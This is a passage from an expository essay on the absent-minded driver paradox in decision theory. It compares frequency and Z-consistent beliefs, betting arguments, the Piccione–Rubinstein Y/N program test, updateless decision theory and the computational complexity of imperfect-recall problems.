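Trips that end badly at the first exit include one visit to an intersection, while the better trips include two. Counting by visits therefore counts the better trips twice, which makes the plan look better even though the trips turn out the same.

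Z-consistent weights remove the discrepancy, but they make the driver's expectations conflict with the die he is about to roll. Each trip home and each trip to the motel puts half of its weight on the first intersection, so the nine trips together put six of their nine units there. Three of those six belong to trips that exit at once. A driver who uses these weights and supposes that he is at the first intersection must therefore expect to exit with probability 1/2, although the die gives 1/3. If he trusts the die and takes only his belief about location from the Z-consistent rule, α is 2/3 and the trip is worth 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, so the discrepancy returns.

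Grove and Halpern conclude that some reasonable assumptions produce no inconsistency, while others justify Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation but remove the appearance of paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein reply briefly that the paper's only aim is to compare the value of one fixed strategy at two times. Whether the driver should switch to another strategy is a separate question.

### A changed value without a changed plan

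Aumann and colleagues develop that distinction in *The Forgetful Passenger*, where the person in the car decides nothing about the route. The car exits at each of two intersections with probability 1/2, and the passenger cannot tell them apart. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection he thinks it twice as likely that he is at the first as at the second, so the probability becomes

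2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Suppose someone offers the driver a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. At the start he would expect to lose $5 on it, and at an intersection he would expect to gain $3.33. It seems odd for him to refuse the ticket at the start when he knows he will soon want to buy it.

The explanation is that a rule of buying at intersections applies at both of them. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, just like one bought at the start. A ticket bought at the second gains $20, and the car gets there half the time. Buying at every intersection is therefore worth −5 + ½ × 20 = $5 per trip. The passenger can work this out before he leaves, plan to buy on the road, and keep to that plan even though his valuation changes on the way.

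Aumann and colleagues add that the same thing can happen without absentmindedness. In a second example, the passenger starts with a 1/3 chance of winning a prize. He is sure to reach two later information sets, and at each of them his chance is 1/2.

The passenger's case is simpler than the driver's in one respect, because buying a ticket does not affect where the car goes, while accepting an offer to give up the trip does. If the driver is offered 1.5 to quit at every intersection he reaches and always accepts, he gets 1.5 on every trip, which is more than the 4/3 he expects without the offers. But a driver who has been refusing such offers values the rest of his trip at 8/5, so he refuses again. If he had considered the offers in the bar, he would have planned to accept, and he would have had no reason to reconsider on the road.

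If the offer instead comes very rarely, and is equally likely on any visit, the driver is right to refuse 1.5, because the trips on which he receives it are worth 8/5 on average. Each valuation is correct for some pattern of offers, so he needs to know how the offers arrive before he can use either.

### Testing the beliefs with bets

Piccione and Rubinstein give a reason for preferring frequency beliefs to Z-consistent ones. In an example from their original article, a fair chance move leads either to a single decision point or to two in succession, and the decision maker cannot tell the three points apart. He plans to continue whenever he can. Z-consistent beliefs assign probability 1/2 to the single point and 1/4 to each of the other two.

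Someone now offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is at the single point and loses $1 otherwise. The bet has an expected value of $0.05 under his Z-consistent beliefs, so he accepts. If he gets the offer at every decision point, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of $0.45. With frequency beliefs, he would give the single point a probability of 1/3, expect to lose $0.30 each time, and refuse.

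The authors call this "a sort of 'money pump'" but say they have no firm view about which beliefs are right. Their caution is reasonable, because the loss arises from the bet coming twice on the longer path. If the bet came exactly once per trip, accepting it would earn five cents on average, and the person with frequency beliefs would turn down a good bet.

Later philosophers have tried to explain why the driver's beliefs should change at an intersection when he already knew he would reach one. As Milano and Perea describe it, Rabinowicz's answer in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* is that the driver's state of mind changes because he realises on the road that he may already have passed the first exit, and so may no longer be able to carry out his whole strategy. In the bar he could still carry out all of it.

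Milano and Perea argue that the driver also learns something when he sees an intersection. They use *centred possibilities*, which specify the time as well as the course of events. The trip has three possible endings, and they divide it into two periods, so there are six possibilities. Seeing an intersection lets the driver rule out the possibility that it is the second period and he has already taken the first exit. If the two periods start out equally likely, ordinary Bayesian updating on the other five gives a probability of 1/(1 + q) that he is at the first intersection, which is the frequency belief, without counting any possibility twice.

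They support this with a betting argument of their own. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3, so that in the bar he gives himself a 2/3 chance of avoiding the disastrous area. Updating raises this to 4/5 at an intersection. If he keeps it at 2/3 instead, a bookmaker can exploit him with two bets:

- In the bar, the driver wins $1.90 if he avoids the disastrous area and loses $2.20 if he does not.
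- At every intersection, he loses $1 if he avoids it and wins $2.10 if he does not.

Each bet is worth taking by the driver's own probabilities, but together they guarantee a loss. A driver who avoids the disastrous area has passed two intersections and lost $2 there, which leaves him ten cents down, the same as a driver who ends up in it. Milano and Perea prove that Bayesian updating in their model is the only way to avoid every sure loss of this form.

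They present the result as support for their own recommendation to continue with probability of about 0.53 on the road. But the bets test only the driver's beliefs about where he is. Aumann and colleagues hold the same beliefs and still recommend continuing with probability 2/3, because they ask what he gains by changing a single action. So no bet of this kind can settle which of them is right about what he should do.

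## Whether a decision program would keep itself

Near the end of their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein turn from the driver's beliefs to his method of deciding, and ask whether he would keep that method after reviewing it. They imagine a program that computes the rational strategy for any problem with the same structure as the driver's. It takes the three payoffs as input and outputs a lottery between exiting and continuing. The driver runs it at every intersection.

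Piccione and Rubinstein then add one line to the program, requiring the driver to type Y or N once the output is ready. If he types Y, the program carries out its output. If he types N, he erases the program and installs another, which continues with a stated probability p* at this intersection and any later one, without prompting him. Intuitively, a driver with a rational program should type Y whatever p* is.

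### Why 4/9 passes and 2/3 fails

Suppose the program's output is to continue with probability 2/3. If the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, frequency beliefs put him at the first with probability 3/5, and typing Y is worth 1.6. Typing N is worth

3/5 × (4p* − 3p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p*) = 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*².

The driver's expected payoff from switching to p* is more than the 1.6 he expects from keeping his program, for every p* strictly between 0 and 2/3. It is 1.75 for p* = 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 1.8 at p* = 1/3. So the driver would erase a program that had given him the best plan.

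For a program that outputs q, the best replacement is (4 − 3q)/6, which equals q only when q = 4/9. The time-consistent plan is therefore the only output that never gives the driver a reason to type N.

The keyboard does make concrete the disputed assumption that the driver has control over a later intersection. Aumann and colleagues found this control mysterious, but here he plainly has it, because a machine makes his choices after N.

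The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, even while he is deciding to type N at this one. He would have faced the same question there, with the same reasons. A driver who always types N for p* = 1/3 does so at the first intersection, and his trips are worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 on average, not 4/3. He also never sees the question twice, so when it appeared he would know that he was at the first intersection. There Y is worth 4/3 and N only 1, so he should type Y. But if he always types Y, N again seems to be worth 1.8, and the reasoning goes in the same circle as in the version without dice.

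The assumption also makes the driver with the 4/9 program reject a better one. Switching to p* = 2/3 whenever he saw the question would raise the value of his trips from 32/27 to 4/3. But if he assumes that any earlier answer was Y, he values keeping his program (Y) at about 1.64 and switching (N) at about 1.54, because he may already be at the second intersection, where continuing lowers his payoff. This result is hard to count in the assumption's favour.

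Piccione and Rubinstein say it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. They take this as further evidence that the model is ambiguous, and do not conclude that 4/9 is the rational answer. They give no example of such a test, but two small changes to their own test each produce one. If the driver saw the question in the bar, he would give up 4/9 for any p* between 4/9 and 8/9. If N applied only to the present intersection, he would give up 4/9 for any p* above 4/9. The 2/3 program passes both tests.

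### Choosing a policy for the whole trip

*Updateless decision theory* is the view that one should keep to the policy that was best before any observation. Applied to the driver, it treats the trip as a short calculation that applies his rule twice, each time with a fresh random number. If the rule returns "exit" the first time, the payoff is 0. If it returns "exit" only the second time, the payoff is 4, and otherwise it is 1. The best rule, the one with the highest average payoff, returns "exit" for a third of the random numbers. The driver can work this out at each intersection and act on it without using the probability that he is at the first one.

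This helps a driver who is already on the road without a plan. He can do the updateless calculation there, knowing that he would do the same calculation at the other intersection, although Aumann and colleagues say that he can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. In the earlier example with payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, he would always continue, although always exiting would also be action-optimal.

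Coordination can still fail when two policies tie. If the driver gets 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 1 for continuing past both, then always exiting and always continuing are equally good. But he could continue at the first and exit at the second, so he needs a tie-breaking rule that gives the same result at both intersections.

An updateless driver would treat the Y/N question as part of the problem. Suppose again that the output is 2/3 and p* is 1/3. If he types N with probability n whenever he sees the question, the trip is worth

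4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3.

This is highest at n = 1/4, where it equals 1.375, slightly more than the original best plan yields. Typing N helps because, if he types it at the first intersection and drives on, he is more likely than usual to exit at the second, which is what he wants. So if he may randomise his answer, he should not type Y whatever p* is, even on a view that recommends 2/3 in the original problem.

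Supporters of the updateless approach complain that action-optimality takes a more complicated route to the same answer. They also point to cases where it approves several plans or, without a die, none. Critics of the updateless approach object that it makes the driver's beliefs about where he is irrelevant to his choice. He may think it 60 per cent likely that he is at the first intersection, and even bet on it, but this doesn't affect whether he exits. Some supporters of the approach also find this unsatisfying.

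The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, evaluate a change of action by its effect on the value of the whole problem as judged at the start. Like Halpern and Pass, they weight each decision point by the probability that the plan reaches it, so the driver's weights are 1 and 2/3:

exit now: 1 × 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3

continue now: 1 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3.

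The comparison is a tie, as it was with probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, but these weights describe the plan, not the driver's opinion about where he is. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues think this way of measuring suits AI agents and teams, and suggest that measuring from the present moment onwards may suit people better.

Updateless theorists and Piccione and Rubinstein agree on which plan to commit to, since the original article already treats commitment to the best advance plan as the normative rule. The remaining dispute is whether a driver can reach the same answer by reasoning from his beliefs at the intersection.

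### Which beliefs go with which view of choice

The driver can keep to his plan if his beliefs and his view of choice are compatible. For each combination of the two, the table shows the probability of continuing that he would not want to change.

| How he regards his choice | Frequency beliefs | Z-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| It settles only his present action | 2/3 | about 0.74 |
| It is evidence of the same choice at the other intersection | about 0.53 | 2/3 |

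With Z-consistent beliefs, a driver who plans to continue with probability q believes he is at the first intersection with probability 1 − q/2. If he controls only his present action, exiting has an expected payoff of 2q and continuing has one of 4 − 4.5q + 1.5q². The two are equal when q is about 0.74. A driver with frequency beliefs who expects to make the same choice everywhere continues with the probability p that maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), so p is about 0.53.

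In the remaining case, each complete trip counts once and the driver chooses for the whole trip, so he again maximises 4p − 3p². This requires the Z-consistent weights for whole trips. If he used that rule only for his probability of being at the first intersection, and the die's probabilities for the rest, he would choose p of about 0.58.

The mismatched pairs give wrong answers because they count the longer trips too often or too seldom. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2017) has a simpler example. Someone chooses once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the occasions apart. Choosing "left" pays 5 after heads, and choosing "right" pays 2 each time after tails. Before the toss, the expected payoff is 2.5 for left and 2 for right.

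With frequency beliefs, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 because she chooses twice after tails. If she also regards her choice as evidence that she makes the same choice on the other occasion, she doubles the payoff from right and so counts the second occasion twice. She then compares 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 with 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 and chooses right.

The opposite error is to leave it out. Suppose left pays 3, so that right is better in advance, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1.5 for left. Someone who gives heads and tails equal probability and considers only her present action compares 1.5 for left with 1 for right, and chooses left.

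The probability of 0.53 that Milano and Perea recommend comes from one of the mismatched pairs. In the bar it is worth about 1.28, less than 4/3. They could reply that calling a pair mismatched because it disagrees with the best advance plan begs the question. That reply is fair, because the table shows how to reach 2/3 from the road but gives no independent reason to aim for it.

The two matched pairs also apply beyond the driver's case. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use both as tests of a plan, and the best plan passes both in every problem with a single decision maker. The evidential test is stricter. Suppose there are three exits, home is at the third and worth 6, and everything else is worth 0. Always exiting passes the test that changes only the present action, because a driver who drives on once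 will leave at the next exit, and driving on from the first exit therefore leads only to the second, which is worth 0. It fails the evidential test because a driver who tossed a coin at each exit would sometimes get home.

When there is only one information set, as here, the plans that pass the evidential test are exactly the best ones. When there are several, a bad plan can pass this test too, because the decision maker still treats her behaviour at the other information sets as fixed.

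### When something else depends on the plan

Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 exactly which plans pass the present-action test with frequency beliefs. A plan passes if and only if the slope of the advance payoff at that plan, measured towards each action, is zero or negative (as restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*). Piccione and Rubinstein had proved that the best plans pass. The new condition also explains why some other plans pass, including the worst plan in the example with payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, where the payoff is at a minimum and its slope is therefore zero.

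The 2024 paper extends this to cases where something other than the person depends on her plan. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected her to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. If she thinks only about what her act can cause, she takes both boxes. But suppose the predictor works by simulating her, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Leaving the $1,000 then causes the million to appear if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real, for an average gain of $499,500.

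Cooper and colleagues show that literal simulation is unnecessary. They weight each thing that depends on the plan by how strongly it responds to a small change in the plan. If the response is smooth and the random draws are independent, the best advance policy always passes the present-action test under the beliefs these weights produce.

The result fails when the response can jump, as with a predictor that reacts only at an exact threshold. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some such problems, no reasonable beliefs about one's location support the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility that she is an exact copy of herself and gives no weight to situations that cannot occur. They also show that the assumption of independent draws is necessary.

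The driver's case is well inside these limits, because his behaviour at the other intersection follows his plan. But the extension makes the beliefs look less like opinions about where one is. Infinitely many sets of weights work in any problem, and they qualify because they track the slope of the advance payoff.

### How hard the answers are to compute

The driver finds his best plan by maximising 4p − 3p², but in larger problems the advice to compute the best policy may be impossible to follow. With imperfect recall, the expected payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions. Conversely, as Tewolde and colleagues restate in their 2026 paper, any problem of maximising a polynomial over such probabilities can be turned into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

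The 2024 paper on imperfect-recall games shows that deciding whether any plan reaches a given value, even approximately, is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This holds even for games with one information set, no chance moves and at most two visits to that set on any path. The driver's problem meets all three conditions and is easy only because he has just two actions.

Plans that pass the present-action test are easier to find. The time needed to find one to modest precision grows only as a power of the size of the problem. For the evidential test, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues prove this only when the number of actions at each information set is bounded. They ask whether agents with limited computing power should therefore prefer causal reasoning. This counts in favour of Aumann and colleagues' test, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also show that plans passing it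 can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

The present-action test has another advantage in games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the test to these games and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this type, although some have no ordinary Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies and some have no evidential equilibrium.

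These computer scientists study forgetting partly because designers may build it into AI systems. In one of their examples, a driving assistant takes over after a serious mistake and has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about him. In another, an agent acts in a test simulation and later in the real world, where it has no access to what it knew in the simulation.

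More recent work often sets absentmindedness aside. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives a way to turn any game without absentminded players into an equivalent one from a class with fast solution methods. The translation cannot always be fast unless P = NP, and it does not cover the driver. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) rules out visiting the same information set twice, a condition named the "Heraclitus property". Its author suggests separating the driver's story from Piccione and Rubinstein's way of modelling it. This approach, similar to one Gilboa had taken, leaves open what the driver should think.

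### Models of the player

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, keep the forgetful agent but describe it only by the outputs it produces after each sequence of inputs. If every policy is available, only a policy without randomness can be the single best one for some goal and environment. Among policies without memory, a random policy can also be the single best, as the driver's random plan is in their example based on the problem.

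They also study the principle, familiar from planning with perfect recall, that the best policy now is still best at the next step. A version of it holds when every policy is available, but they construct a case with limited memory where it fails. So a plan can stop looking best halfway through in problems other than the absent-minded driver's. However, their model leaves out the agent's internal reasoning, which is what the Y/N test was about.

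Piccione and Rubinstein had wanted models of the reasoning itself. They observe that Ken Binmore, in a 1996 note on imperfect recall, and Lipman both argue that a strategy other than the best advance plan can be reasonable. By 1997 they thought everyone agreed that certain details are crucial, such as whether the driver remembers his strategy and what prompts him to reconsider it. There was less agreement on whether the standard tree could handle them.

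Piccione and Rubinstein side with Binmore, who thought the right way to proceed would remain mysterious without "satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". They think decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers here. In their view, there are several reasonable ways to analyse the driver's problem, and a formal theorist can at most clarify some of the logic of each.
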